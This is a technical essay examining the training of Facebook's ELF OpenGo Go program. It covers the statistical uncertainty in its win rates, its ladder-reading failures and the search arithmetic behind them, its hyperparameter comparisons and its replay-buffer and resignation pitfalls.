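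Facebook's announcement makes much bolder claims, which the measurements do not support. It describes ELF OpenGo as learning in the opposite direction from people, focusing more on the late stages than on the opening or the middle, and it treats this as a sign of a broader limitation of reinforcement learning (training by reward, as in self-play). But the middle and late moves improved together, and overfitting explains at least some of the lag in the opening.

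### How much of the swing could be luck?

The dullest explanation for the swings in the win rates is that Facebook played too few test games. For two equal players, the standard error of a win rate, its typical deviation by chance, is:

```
standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / number of games)
```

This gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, or about 35 Elo points, for 100 games, and half that for 400, the number played in AlphaGo Zero's promotion matches. Chance produces larger differences across a whole curve. If 30 equally strong checkpoints each played 100 games against the prototype, the best and worst would typically finish about 20 percentage points apart. With 400 games each, the gap would be about 10 points.

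Tian and colleagues do not state how many games each checkpoint played or give error bars for the curves, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for fluctuating strength. The uncertainty can be large even after hundreds of games. When KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo's final model, Wu reported a lead of 69 Elo points, plus or minus 36 at two standard errors.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) shows how easily such tests can mislead. It compares three late checkpoints in 100-game matches against the chess program Stockfish. With 400 searches per move, the checkpoints scored 51.5%, 52.0% and 44.0%, an apparent loss of 56 Elo points from the second to the third. With 64 searches per move, against a weaker setting of Stockfish, the third checkpoint scored best. Given the number of draws, the drop of 8 percentage points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so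 chance could easily have caused it.

Test games can also repeat each other, and a hundred games that share a few openings contain less information than a hundred different ones. Outside training, ELF OpenGo always plays the move with the most visits, so two fixed networks may repeat much of the same opening from game to game, varying only through small differences in the search. Wu's tournaments added some randomness to the first 20 turns for this reason, and the chess matches used 50 different openings, each played twice.

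The order in which games finish can also bias a result. Tian and colleagues warn against starting 1,000 games and counting the first 400 to end, because this favours short games. Uberdude noticed the effect in matches between ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo tended to trail early because its ladder blunders lost games quickly, and it did better in the long games that finished later.

Sampling noise would explain why the swings did not shrink at lower learning rates, since it depends on the number of games and not on the size of the updates. It is a less convincing explanation for the extension at a learning rate of 0.00001. If Facebook tested those checkpoints with as many games as before, noise alone should not have made the results more erratic. Noise also explains the swings against the weaker opponents less well, because it moves a win rate of 90% less than one of 50%. Over 100 games,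 the standard error is 3 percentage points at 90% and 5 at 50%.

A better test would compare the results against all three opponents. Because the matches are separate, luck would produce dips at different checkpoints for each opponent, while a real loss of strength should usually appear against all three at the same checkpoints. Tian and colleagues report similar trends against all three but do not say whether the dips coincide. Replaying the matches with the released checkpoints would settle the question.

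### Choosing the final model

At the end of the run, the model won about 60% of its games against the prototype, a lead of 70 Elo points. The "final model" is an earlier checkpoint, taken at 1.29 million minibatches. Its lead over the prototype was about 150 points, which corresponds to a 70% win rate.

If strength really fluctuates, choosing a good checkpoint is a sensible way to benefit. If Facebook compared 20 late checkpoints whose true strengths varied with a standard deviation of 43 points, the best would typically be 80 points above the average, which is the whole gap between 70 and 150.

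Selecting the best checkpoint can also create an apparent lead when all the checkpoints are equally strong. Suppose instead that all 20 had a true win rate of 60% against the prototype and that each played 100 games. The highest score would typically be about 69%, again close to the figure for the final model. With 400 games each, it would be about 65%. A second match with new games would remove this bias, because the luck of the first would not carry over. Tian and colleagues do not say how many checkpoints they compared or whether the 150 points come from new games.

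Results against Leela Zero offer a rough check on the final model's 150-point lead over the prototype. The final model won about 36% of its games against Leela Zero's network 204. Uberdude notes that the slightly retrained prototype had won 33.5% against network 200 in an earlier test. The difference is about 20 Elo points, well within the margin of error. This does not refute the 150-point lead, because the Leela Zero networks differed and the retrained prototype may have been stronger than the original. But a model can gain much more against the opponent used to measure its progress than against a program from a different project.

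### Forgetting, or a different opponent

If part of the fluctuation is real, one possible cause is catastrophic forgetting. About 13 new games were added per minibatch, so the replay buffer turned over completely roughly every 38,000 minibatches. If the network's games stopped producing a certain kind of position, examples of it would soon disappear from the buffer, and the network might then play such positions badly until they became common again. The decline in the Nash ratings lasted for more than two turnovers, long enough for this to happen. The test on fixed ladder positions is more direct evidence that the network could forget, because it lost and regained skill on them.

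A program that forgets a particular skill may do no worse against an opponent who never creates the positions that require it. This raises the other possibility, that the results depended on which players faced each other as well as on the strength of each.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that this is normal. They picture the strategies in a game such as Go as a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents the number of cycles among strategies at that level. In this picture, a program can steadily get stronger overall and still do better or worse against particular opponents at about its own level.

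Cycles exist among real Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues re-examined results from the first AlphaGo paper. A version with a value network beat one with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat another program, Zen, in all their games, but Zen beat the value version in 60% of theirs. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

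KataGo's author, David Wu, later described how such mismatches arise. In January 2021, Yamashita (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, told a mailing list about new code for the Computer Go Server, where programs play each other for ratings. In the discussion that followed, Wu explained that some openings blatantly violate Elo's assumptions. His main example was the flying dagger, an extremely complicated corner sequence. Between certain pairs of programs, such as one KataGo network and ELF, perhaps 30% of games go into this sequence. The two programs may then happen to play the same moves every time and reach a position that one of them misjudges. Another pair may never reach that position. Wu named ladders as the other obvious cause, since some programs handle them well and others can barely read them.

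This could produce large swings between checkpoints that are almost equally strong. Suppose 30% of a checkpoint's games against the prototype follow such a path and the checkpoint wins 90% of them, while the other games are even. Its win rate is 62%. Some updates later, a slight change in how the network rates moves leads those games down a different branch, where the checkpoint wins only 10%. Its win rate falls to 38%, although nothing else about its play has changed. Smaller updates would not necessarily prevent this, because a tiny change in the network can reverse a close choice between two moves.

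Tian and colleagues take the similar trends against three opponents as a sign that the choice of opponent matters little. But all three are versions of the prototype, so they may share its opening preferences and blind spots. A more varied set of opponents would have been a stronger test. As another remedy, Wu proposed starting test games from many positions taken from human games at around move 20, and having each pair of programs play every position twice, with the colours swapped.

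A program's rating on the server can depend heavily on its opponents. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, reconnected a version with the same network and hardware as one from three years earlier. He expected it to be about equally strong, but its rating was about 450 points lower. He suspected that the change in the pool of opponents had caused the drop.

More test games and more varied opponents could help show which of these explanations is right for the checkpoints that Facebook released. But Facebook carried out only one full run, so these tests would not reveal whether a second would have fluctuated in the same way. Repeated runs are now practical on smaller problems. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) trains each of its chess and 9-by-9 Go programs five times from different random starting points. Every checkpoint from every run then plays in a single tournament,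 and the paper reports the average, highest and lowest Elo ratings among the five runs.

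## Ladders: learned slowly, lost and relearned

A win rate reflects all of a program's strengths and weaknesses, as well as luck. Facebook also tracked a single skill by testing checkpoints from throughout the training run on the same ladder positions.

Tian and colleagues collected 100 games from the Computer Go Server, where the prototype had been playing other programs. Each game contained a ladder, and they took the position in which it was decisive. They rotated and reflected each position to get eight versions, for 800 positions in all. Then they had successive checkpoints choose a move in each position and measured the rate of "mistake moves".

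The mistake rate fluctuated a great deal. It fell while the learning rate stayed the same, rose after Facebook cut the learning rate, and then fell again. It never reached zero, even for checkpoints that were already beating the prototype in most games. Raising the number of rollouts per move from 1,600 to 6,400 generally reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them.

The paper plots these results as a curve on an axis from 0 to about 0.6, and its text gives no mistake rate for any checkpoint, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size.

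### What counts as a mistake

Eight versions of one position pose the same problem, so the set is hardly more informative than 100 separate positions. If the true mistake rate is 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 independent positions and 1.4 with 800.

That uncertainty applies to ladders in general. The rises and falls are on firmer ground, because every checkpoint faced the same positions. If one checkpoint handles a position correctly and a later one doesn't, something in its play has probably changed. (Not always, because a close decision can come out differently when the same network searches the same position twice.)

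The choice of positions is a bigger problem. They all come from one model's games, and Tian and colleagues call the set difficult without explaining how they selected it. If they looked for ladders that the prototype had misplayed, the set would contain many positions that the prototype handles badly and few easy ones. A 20% mistake rate on such a set would not mean that the program misplays a fifth of ladders in general.

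The paper also does not define a mistake move. It could be any move except the best one, or only the losing move that the prototype chose in the original game. Under the second definition, a checkpoint that chose a different losing move would not be counted as making a mistake. Ecosyste.ms' *ELF*, a copy of the project's documentation, mentions "just over 100 ladder scenarios" among the released files but gives no scoring rule either.

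The results also do not separate the side that chases from the side that runs. This matters because a network can score well without reading ladders, by assuming the same outcome for all of them. Suppose the ladder works in 70 of the 100 positions. A network that treats every ladder as working would make mistakes in 30% of the positions, and one that treats every ladder as failing would make mistakes in 70%. If a network shifted back and forth between these assumptions during training, its mistake rate would rise and fall even though its ability to read ladders had not changed.

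Something like this may have happened in another program. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a discussion MikeKyle started among Go players in 2018, a 2-dan player called moha recalled that early Leela Zero's tendency to play ladders had oscillated. Moha thought it depended on whether a network's training had included more won or lost ladders. *How LZ reads out ladders*, a later forum test of Leela Zero, treats good and bad ladders separately for each side to guard against this effect.

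### Ladder blunders in real games

ELF OpenGo made both kinds of mistake. In one example in the paper, the program, as Black, plays out a ladder that it wrongly evaluated as good for Black. In the fourth of the published professional games, it extended stones that it could not save, and the professional captured two of them. Uberdude, in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, considered whether this was a deliberate sacrifice to make a later ladder breaker more effective. But it would have been a large loss for that purpose, and the program's value estimate swung so much that Uberdude thought it was simply confused.

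One of the eight value curves that Tian and colleagues plot is probably from this game. When their paper came out, Uberdude matched the game to the curve that falls to nearly −0.5, or a 25% chance of winning. At least one of the sudden drops therefore seems to have involved a ladder. The program soon took the lead again.

The program made this blunder even though, according to PyTorch, it ran the full 80,000 rollouts per move in that game, more than 12 times as many as the larger setting in the ladder test.

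ELF OpenGo also lost games by misreading ladders. Uberdude found one such loss among Leela Zero's 18 wins in the 998-game series. Even if ladders had decided all 18, they would account for losses in less than 2% of the prototype's games against that opponent. The share may have been larger against stronger opponents, since ladder blunders also caused the quick losses that Uberdude noticed in matches with Leela Zero.

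The new model still had the problem. Another player in the same discussion linked to a game in which v2 failed at a ladder with 1,600 visits per move. The player also gave examples of similar failures at the same setting by Leela Zero and by Minigo, another open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. The mistakes therefore occurred in real games and in more than one program. These examples can't be used to estimate how often they occurred, because players link to the games that go wrong and nobody counted the ladders that the programs read correctly.

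Facebook could have added a fix for ladders, as DeepMind's first AlphaGo received the outcome of a ladder search as part of its input, which a passage quoted in *Deep learning and ladder blindness* confirms. AlphaGo Zero dropped this help to learn from the rules alone. Uberdude reports that a Facebook developer confirmed the ladder trouble and said the team had added no special fix because it wanted to stay true to that approach.

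In the slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, project leader Yuandong Tian, Zitnick and colleagues answer "No" to the question of whether they solved the ladder problem. They attribute the program's strength to its playing other moves to avoid such situations. The slides also list 27 wins and no losses against Taiwanese professionals with only 2,000 rollouts per move, close to the setting at which v2 misplayed its ladder, so avoidance evidently worked well enough against human opponents.

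### Can the network see across the board?

Tian and colleagues suspect that the network's design causes its difficulty with ladders. ELF OpenGo's network is convolutional, so each layer recalculates every point on the board from the points around it, using the same filters everywhere. This is a good inductive bias for local shapes, because a pattern learned in one corner can be recognised in the others. They think it is the wrong bias for ladders, and that the network memorises specific situations instead.

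The network is deep enough to connect opposite corners of the board, so distance alone cannot be the obstacle. In AlphaGo Zero's design, which ELF OpenGo follows, each filter covers 3 by 3 points, so a layer can pass information one line further in any direction, including diagonally. The network has one such layer at the start and two in each of its 20 blocks, 41 in all, and crossing the board takes 18. Information about a ladder breaker in the far corner can therefore reach the start of the chase by the ninth block, leaving 11 blocks to use it. A five-block network has only 11 of these layers, too few to span the longest ladders. *How LZ reads out ladders* likewise predicts that networks of five or six blocks will need to play out most of a ladder, while networks of 20 or 40 will judge it immediately.

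Training may not find a way to use that reach. Human players have a shortcut, which John Fairbairn calls the "rule of six" in MikeKyle's thread. Only stones in a band six lines wide along the ladder's path normally matter, so a player can check that band instead of reading out the moves. Moha suggests that a network might do the same by comparing the closest stones on two neighbouring diagonals and using their colours and distances to work out who wins.

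To do this, the network has to pass a message such as "the next stone this way is white" along the diagonal, one line per layer, until it reaches the ladder. Each layer applies the same filters everywhere on the board, but the filters differ between layers, so a network that has learned to pass the message through five layers must learn every further step separately to pass it through 15. A message that stops halfway is of little use for a long ladder. Moha guesses that this is close to the limit of what ordinary training can find.

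This makes the suspicion about inductive bias plausible, at least in the weak form that convolution makes ladders hard but not impossible to learn. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* identifies a small part of Leela Zero's network, also convolutional, that is causally responsible for detecting ladder breakers. A network that only memorised whole positions would not need such a part.

Facebook's test included each ladder in all eight orientations, so it could have provided some evidence on whether the network was memorising ladders. A player who understands a ladder gives the same answer in every orientation, but a network that has memorised particular cases may answer correctly in one and fail in another. Tian and colleagues do not report whether the checkpoints were consistent across orientations.

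### Why more search helps only a little

In its announcement, Facebook also blames the search, arguing that it is unlikely to play a long ladder correctly throughout, even when it is likely to get each move right. The arithmetic supports this, since with a 95% chance of getting each move right, the probability of 40 correct moves in a row is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

That would be the chance of success for a program that chose every move at random and had only one try. Despite its name, Monte Carlo tree search doesn't work like that, because it keeps every position it has reached and can go one move further the next time it follows the same moves.

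What the search does with a ladder can be estimated from the PUCT rule. If all moves have the same average value, each move's share of the visits approaches the probability that the policy gave it. Suppose the policy gives every correct move in the ladder the same probability p. Then:

```
rollouts that follow the ladder for d moves  ≈  total rollouts × p^d
```

With 1,600 rollouts and p = 0.95, about 200 rollouts reach the 40th move. The 13% is therefore the share of rollouts that reach that move, not the probability that the search reaches it at all.

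The estimate looks much worse when the policy puts less probability on each ladder move. The table shows roughly how many moves into a ladder the search gets before the number of rollouts on the path drops to ten.

| Probability of each ladder move | 1,600 rollouts | 6,400 rollouts | 80,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99 | 126 | 175 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 61 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 29 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

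A ladder across the whole board, like the 63-move example described earlier, is within easy reach at a probability of 0.95 but out of reach at 0.8, even with the search used against the professionals. At a given probability, quadrupling the rollouts always adds the same number of moves, 13 at 0.9 and only two at 0.5. This fits what Tian and colleagues found when they went from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts. The larger search can handle ladders that were slightly too long for the smaller one, but longer ladders stay out of reach.

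In practice the average values differ, and the search favours moves with higher averages. If the network correctly evaluates the positions a few moves into a ladder, it will guide the search well without the search having to reach the end, but if it misjudges them, the search may abandon the ladder before reaching the position that would correct the error. So the search handles ladders no better than the network does, unless the ladder is short.

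Even if the search reads the ladder to its end, it may do so too late, because it compares averages. Suppose 1,000 rollouts through a move have returned an average of 0.3, and the search then finds that the stones die, so that every further rollout returns −0.8. The move's average stays above zero for another 375 rollouts. In a search of 1,600 rollouts, the program may have to move before the average has fallen far enough to change its choice.

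### One length at a time

Training should gradually correct such errors, and Facebook's announcement suggests why it took so long. According to the announcement, the program, with its current design, probably learned ladders by brute force and needed extra training for each extra length of ladder. The slides illustrate this with a sequence of three boards. The program runs out a ladder and loses on the first, runs out a shorter ladder and loses on the second, and doesn't run on the third. According to the slides, value propagates very slowly because only one long path is correct.

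A network would learn ladders roughly as follows. At first it keeps extending stones that cannot escape, and the search detects the loss only near the edge of the board, a few moves before the capture. Training then lowers the network's evaluation of these positions. The search can now detect the loss a few moves earlier, because it only has to reach a position that the network already evaluates correctly. As this repeats, the program stops extending sooner and sooner, until it no longer plays the first extension.

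A rough calculation shows how long this might take. Suppose the search gets seven moves into the ladder, as in the bottom row of the table, so that nine such steps cover 63 moves. If each step needed one complete turnover of the replay buffer, about 38,000 minibatches, all nine would take about 340,000. That is nearly a quarter of the run, which is late compared with other tactics but still well before the end.

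Slow propagation can therefore explain the delay more easily than the mistakes that remained. It could explain those mistakes too if the network had to learn different lengths, directions and arrangements of nearby stones more or less separately, but that explanation also depends on the network's inductive bias.

Facebook's claim that each extra length of ladder needs extra training is untested, as far as the paper shows, because it reports only one mistake rate for all lengths together. If the claim is right, early checkpoints should fail on nearly all but the shortest ladders, and later ones should master the rest in order of length. This would be easy to test by sorting the released positions by length and running the released checkpoints on them.

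### Avoiding ladders and forgetting them

Strong players rarely play a ladder to the end, because the side that is caught gives up the stones and plays elsewhere if it works, and the other side never starts it if it fails. Ladders still affect the game, because a stone that would break a potential ladder on the far side of the board is worth something even if neither player ever starts that ladder. A program that starts from zero has to learn everything at once. Mike Novack, another player in *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, points out that human learners first practise on ladders that are actually on the board and take up potential ones only much later.

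As a network gets better at ladders, its self-play games contain fewer that are played to the end, so the buffer loses the clearest examples of how they turn out. The same happens when a network avoids ladders because it cannot read them. According to moha, ELF OpenGo was said to have come to treat ladders as dangers that usually favour the opponent. That is hearsay, but it agrees with the explanation in Tian's slides.

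MikeKyle suggested that a program that recognises the start of a ladder but not its outcome might treat it as a coin toss, avoiding ladders when it is ahead and looking for them when it is behind. A gamble worth 0 is a bad deal when the program's value estimate is 0.4 and a good one when it is −0.4. Moha objected that a ladder is unlikely to be an even gamble against an opponent who can read it. In self-play, however, the opponent can't read it either, so training may not correct the mistake. If MikeKyle is right, the same network should handle the same kind of ladder differently depending on the score elsewhere on the board. Nobody in the thread checked this, and Facebook's test does not separate the positions by who was ahead.

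Avoidance could also explain how the network lost a skill it had already learned. Once played-out ladders become rare in its games, the network may forget how to handle them until its own blunders bring them back. This is a reasonable but untested guess. Someone could test it by counting played-out ladders in the 20 million released self-play games and checking whether the count rises shortly after the mistake rate does.

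### The setback after each cut

None of this explains why ladder play got worse when the learning rate dropped, even though smaller updates should disturb existing knowledge less. Tian and colleagues report the pattern without offering a cause, and every explanation so far is untested.

The main run had only two cuts, and on a curve that fluctuates a lot, a rise after any given point is not very surprising. If a rise followed any given point about half the time, both cuts would be followed by one by chance about one time in four. The size and duration of the setbacks could make coincidence less likely, but the paper does not report them.

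One possible cause is that the policy put more probability on its usual moves. A lower learning rate lets a network fit the positions in its buffer more precisely, and most of those have nothing to do with ladders. If this shrank the probabilities of rarer moves, the search might no longer explore the right move in a ladder, and the network would need new games to relearn it. If so, the mistake rate should rise less at 6,400 rollouts than at 1,600, because a longer search depends less on the policy's initial probabilities.

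A more mundane possible cause is the restart of the training system at each cut in the learning rate. Tian and colleagues do not say whether the games in the replay buffer survived these restarts. They describe the buffer as 50 queues, each with a minimum of 200 games, so training could begin with as few as 10,000 games, 2% of the buffer's capacity. They set the minimum because the network otherwise began to learn from very few games and quickly overfitted. If the buffer was empty after each restart, the network may have trained for a while on a narrow selection of games with few ladders, then recovered as the buffer filled. The setback would then have little to do with the learning rate.

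Two short experiments could separate these causes. One would restart the system from the checkpoint at 500,000 minibatches with the learning rate unchanged. The other would cut the learning rate without emptying the buffer. At the speed of the original run, 100,000 minibatches of either experiment would take about a day on Facebook's 2,000 GPUs.

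## Which training choices mattered

Tian and colleagues do not report either restart experiment, but they did run four controlled comparisons of other settings.

| Choice | What varied | Where Facebook tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_puct | 0.5, 1.5 and 5.0 | shortened training runs | 1.5 did best |
| Training mode | AlphaZero's or AlphaGo Zero's | 12-hour training runs of a small network | 100:0 for AlphaZero's |
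| Virtual loss constant | seven values from 0.1 to 5.0 | games by the finished prototype | no value beat the default of 1.0 |
| Rollouts per move | doubled for one side | games by the final model | White won 80–90% with the extra rollouts, Black 55–75% |

The first two comparisons changed how a network learned, while the other two changed how a finished network searched. The latter two fit Facebook AI Research's (2019) description of the experiments as modifying individual features during evaluation. The paper's appendices add practical lessons from development, mostly without figures.

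### How widely to search

The constant c_puct sets the weight of the search's exploration bonus. Two calculations illustrate the effect of the three tested values. The first uses the earlier example of move B, which has a policy probability of 0.05 and got a poor first rating of −0.3, while its rival averages 0.20. The second finds the worse move's share of 1,600 rollouts when the policy gives two moves equal probability and one is worse by 0.1.

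| c_puct | Rollouts before the second visit to B | Share of visits to the worse move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,700 | 6% |
| 1.5 | about 250 | 15% |
| 5.0 | about 70 | 32% |

With c_puct at 0.5, a search of 1,600 rollouts never revisits move B. At 5.0 it revisits B quickly, but it spends nearly a third of its rollouts on an inferior move. This happens at every branching point, so the search doesn't reach as deep. Training also moves the policy towards these visit shares, so a high c_puct teaches the network to spread probability more evenly across moves.

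Tian and colleagues trained one network at each value and tracked its win rate against the prototype. They lowered the learning rate after 290,000 minibatches instead of 500,000. The network trained with a value of 1.5 was clearly the strongest.

The three values are far apart, so the result can rule out settings that are far off but can't show which setting is best. Smaller differences may hardly matter. Minigo's developers, who rebuilt AlphaGo Zero independently, report in *Results*, the log of their runs, that they tried values between 0.8 and 2.0 and saw no real difference, although they were changing much else in the same run.

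Tian and colleagues also do not say whether each network used its own training value in the test games. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) points out that the best value for training need not be the best for play, because training needs more exploration. The network trained at 5.0 may have done badly partly because it also played at 5.0.

### Waiting for the promotion match

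Facebook's system could run in two modes. AlphaGo Zero mode includes the promotion match and involves a lot of waiting. Training pauses until the self-play workers have produced a set number of games, and whenever a new network wins promotion, every worker discards its unfinished games. AlphaZero mode has no promotion match, and training and self-play run without waiting for each other.

Tian and colleagues trained a network of 5 blocks and 64 filters in each mode for 12 hours (a day, according to their slides). The network trained in AlphaZero mode won all 100 games against the other, which supports a lead of roughly 600 Elo points or more.

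The comparison gave both modes the same time and hardware, but not the same number of games. On Facebook's machines, AlphaZero mode produced self-play games more than five times as fast, which could explain the whole result. It also raised the number of new games per minibatch by about half, which reduces overfitting. The experiment therefore shows that waiting for promotion matches slows training, but not whether the matches change how much a network learns from the same number of games.

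Tian and colleagues also do not report which mode gave steadier progress. The promotion match seems the feature most likely to reduce the swings in strength, because it keeps weaker checkpoints out of self-play. A group with spare computing power might accept slower training for the sake of steadier progress, but the 100:0 result does not show whether the promotion match provides it.

### Searching in batches

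A GPU is fast only when it evaluates many positions together. According to PyTorch, ELF OpenGo ran two search threads in most of the published professional games and grouped each thread's rollouts into batches of 16. The search counts temporary losses, called virtual losses, along each path already taken so that the 16 rollouts don't all follow the same one. The virtual loss constant sets how many losses it counts.

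Facebook had the prototype play against itself with different constants:

| Constant | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against 1.0 | 22% | 37% | 49% | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |

Too small a constant concentrates the rollouts on too few moves, and too large a one pushes them onto bad moves. The worst setting, 0.1, lowers playing strength by about 220 Elo points. The paper does not give the number of games, and the last three figures are out of order, which suggests a margin of error of several percentage points. There is no sign of a difference between 0.5 and 1.0.

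The best constant probably depends on the rest of the search. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) tested searches with batches of 32 in 400 games per setting against a search that evaluated 64 positions one at a time. With eight batches per move, a constant of 3 won 21% of games and a constant of 1 won 13%. With 32 batches, constants from 1 to 4 all won between 75% and 79%. A larger search can make up for more badly chosen rollouts. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* found that batching itself also did less harm in larger searches. Running 16 rollouts at once lowered its program's rating by about 235 Elo points at 100 searches per move, but by only 45 at 1,000, which was within the margin of error.

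Facebook tested virtual loss only in play, but Minigo's developers suspected that it also harmed training. A ladder has only one correct path, so if the search must choose eight different positions at a time, one rollout can follow that path while the other seven go elsewhere and drag down the average result. The developers therefore cut the batch from eight to two for a whole training run. The resulting program was slightly stronger, but the difference was within the normal variation between their runs, and the program still had trouble with ladders.

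Changing the provisional value that the search gives to unvisited moves did help. Minigo had been using the average value of the position before the move. During a later run, its developers read on a forum that AlphaGo Zero had counted unvisited moves as losses, and they switched to that. The search then followed one line much further before trying another. Strength rose sharply, and for the first time a Minigo network could read ladders consistently.

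The drawback is that the search takes longer to try an unlikely move for the first time. In the example of move B, a starting value of −1 instead of 0 delays the first visit from about 35 rollouts to about 290. In ladders, the extra depth evidently helps more than the delay hurts, at least once the policy rates the ladder moves as likely.

Minigo's developers made the switch partway through a run, and a fresh run with the new setting was similarly strong. This is good evidence, though not a controlled experiment. The developers at first wondered whether the new network was only beating older networks by playing ladders those networks couldn't read, but results against outside programs convinced them that it was really stronger. Tian and colleagues did not test this setting.

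### Twice the rollouts

In the last controlled comparison, Facebook had the final model play itself with twice as many rollouts on one side, at levels from 800 to 25,600 rollouts per move. White won 80–90% of games when it had the larger search. Black won 55–75% when it had the larger search, and its win rate fell towards 50% at the highest levels. Tian and colleagues conclude that Black gains less and less from extra rollouts and has a skill ceiling.

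A White advantage at equal rollouts explains most of the difference. Let D be the value of doubling in Elo points and W the advantage of playing White with 7.5 points of komi. White's lead with the larger search is then D + W, and Black's is D − W. In their slides, Tian and colleagues give typical win rates of about 85% and 65%:

```
D + W = 301
D − W = 108
D ≈ 204,  W ≈ 97
```

Doubling the rollouts is worth about 200 points to either colour, and White wins 64% of games at equal rollouts. The 200-point figure agrees with a second experiment, in which Facebook played the prototype against the final model so that the two sides used different networks.

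The same reasoning can explain Black's apparent ceiling. If the player with the larger search wins 50% of games as Black and still wins 85% as White, D and W are both about 150. Doubling the rollouts still makes Black much stronger, but only enough to offset White's advantage, which grows because stronger players waste less of it. Matches at equal rollouts would have measured W directly, but Tian and colleagues report none.

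The ELF OpenGo paper also cites the gain from doubling the amount of search as a sign that the network's capacity limits the program's strength. That is possible, but a network that had not finished learning would also benefit from more search.

All these games used a finished network, so they do not show how many rollouts self-play needs. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (Lees and Matiisen, 2026) found that the number of self-play rollouts was the most critical of all its settings, and that results deteriorated below 128 rollouts per move. Tablut is a much smaller game than Go, a Nordic board game in which one side tries to capture a king and the other tries to help it escape.

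### Lessons from bugs and bottlenecks

The lessons in the appendices come from problems during development. They are useful warnings, but Facebook rarely measured how much harm each problem did.

One training choice concerns batch normalisation, a step that rescales the output of each filter by its average and spread. In training, the network takes these figures from the current minibatch. In play it has no minibatch, so it uses stored running averages. Because the network changes continually during training, these averages partly describe older versions of it, and it behaves slightly differently in play. Tian and colleagues at Facebook ran 50 extra minibatches after every 1,000 and stored their plain averages, and they report noticeably better and more consistent results. Minigo's developers, who had set up batch normalisation wrongly in their first run, thought the error had probably slowed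 progress tenfold.

The ratio of new games to minibatches also mattered. The main run added 13 games per minibatch, and Tian and colleagues found that going well below 10 hindered learning, probably through severe overfitting. They trained on one machine with eight GPUs because a second machine would have used games twice as fast without producing any.

The limit of 10 does not apply generally, because AlphaGo Zero trained successfully with 7 at the same minibatch size. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, short tests that used each new position 4, 6.25 or 8 times on average produced similar strength. Even at 4 uses, the chess program drew about 260 positions per game, more than the 205 that ELF OpenGo would have drawn at its limit. The safe amount of reuse seems to depend on the game, the network and the variety of the positions.

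Overfitting is most dangerous at the start of training, when the replay buffer is nearly empty. Training draws about 2 million positions between consecutive checkpoints, which is four per game when the buffer is full at 500,000 games. The figure rises to about 200 per game with 10,000 games, the minimum that Facebook set, and would be 4,000 with only 500.

A larger buffer is not always better, because old games come from weaker networks. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), which describes a program trained without search, halved its buffer during the project for this reason.

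The bias towards short games makes strength harder to measure, and it can also harm training in AlphaGo Zero mode. Suppose the server starts 1,000 promotion games and counts only the first 400 to finish. If the new network wins 60% of those but only 45% of the 600 longer games, its true win rate is 51%, but the server records 60% and promotes the network. Repeated promotions like this would favour networks that win quickly over networks that win more often.

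Facebook once accidentally trained the program with the policy term of the loss multiplied by 1/362, perhaps because someone averaged over the policy's 362 outputs instead of adding them up. The value estimate then improved much faster than the policy. The program still reached amateur dan level, roughly that of a strong club player, but improved extremely slowly after that.

Tian and colleagues infer that a search guided only by a value estimate has a low maximum strength in Go. This is plausible because if the policy rated all 362 moves equally, 1,600 rollouts would allow only four or five per move, and the search would reach little further than the opponent's reply. The accident is not a clean test, though, because the policy was still learning, but from a much weaker signal. The slides overstate the case by describing it as training without a policy.

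### How early resignations feed on themselves

A program in self-play resigns when its value estimate falls below a threshold. This saves computation and keeps the buffer from filling with endgames whose winner is already clear. It is also risky because the network's own estimate decides the result it later learns from.

Early in the main run, ELF OpenGo's network began to overrate White's chances. Black's value estimates were therefore too low, and it resigned games it could still have won. The buffer filled with short games that White had won, and the network trained on them.

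The network's input indicates whose turn it is, so if White wins most of the games in the buffer, the network can predict results fairly well without using the positions of the stones. The table shows the best estimate based on colour alone and the resulting average value loss.

| Games won by White | Estimate when Black is to move | Value loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | −0.6 | 0.64 |
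| 90% | −0.8 | 0.36 |

The value loss falls even though the network has learned nothing about Go. Tian and colleagues saw such a dip at the start of their run. The next network overrates White even more, and Black resigns sooner. At an estimate of −0.8, Black could be close to resigning on an empty board, since most of Minigo's runs had resignation thresholds between −0.8 and −0.95.

An adjustable resignation threshold should prevent this, but the measurement it depends on arrives late. ELF OpenGo adjusts its threshold to keep wrongful resignations, in which the side that resigned would have won, at 5%. A program can measure that rate only by playing some games to the end without resignation, and those games take longest. In Minigo's system, the 90% of games that allowed resignation finished before the 10% that served as a check, and a new network could fill the buffer with bad results in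 the meantime.

Facebook broke the loop by sampling equal numbers of games won by Black and by White. Colour alone then no longer predicts the winner, and the loss from ignoring the stones returns to 1.00, so the network has to use the position to lower its loss. According to the paper, the value loss recovered once the buffer held varied games, then stayed level for the rest of training.

Equal sampling works only if the buffer holds enough wins for each colour. If White has won 90% of the games in a full buffer of 500,000, the 50,000 games that Black won supply half of the training positions, and each is used nine times as often as a game that White won. A buffer of 10,000 games would hold only 1,000 Black wins, few enough for the network to memorise. This may be why the slides call a large buffer the key to the problem, while the paper credits the sampling. Facebook does not report a run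 that used only one of the two remedies.

The sampling may also skew the network's evaluations slightly. If White wins 64% of even games, as estimated above, a network trained on equal numbers of Black and White wins will overestimate Black's chances. Tian and colleagues do not discuss this.

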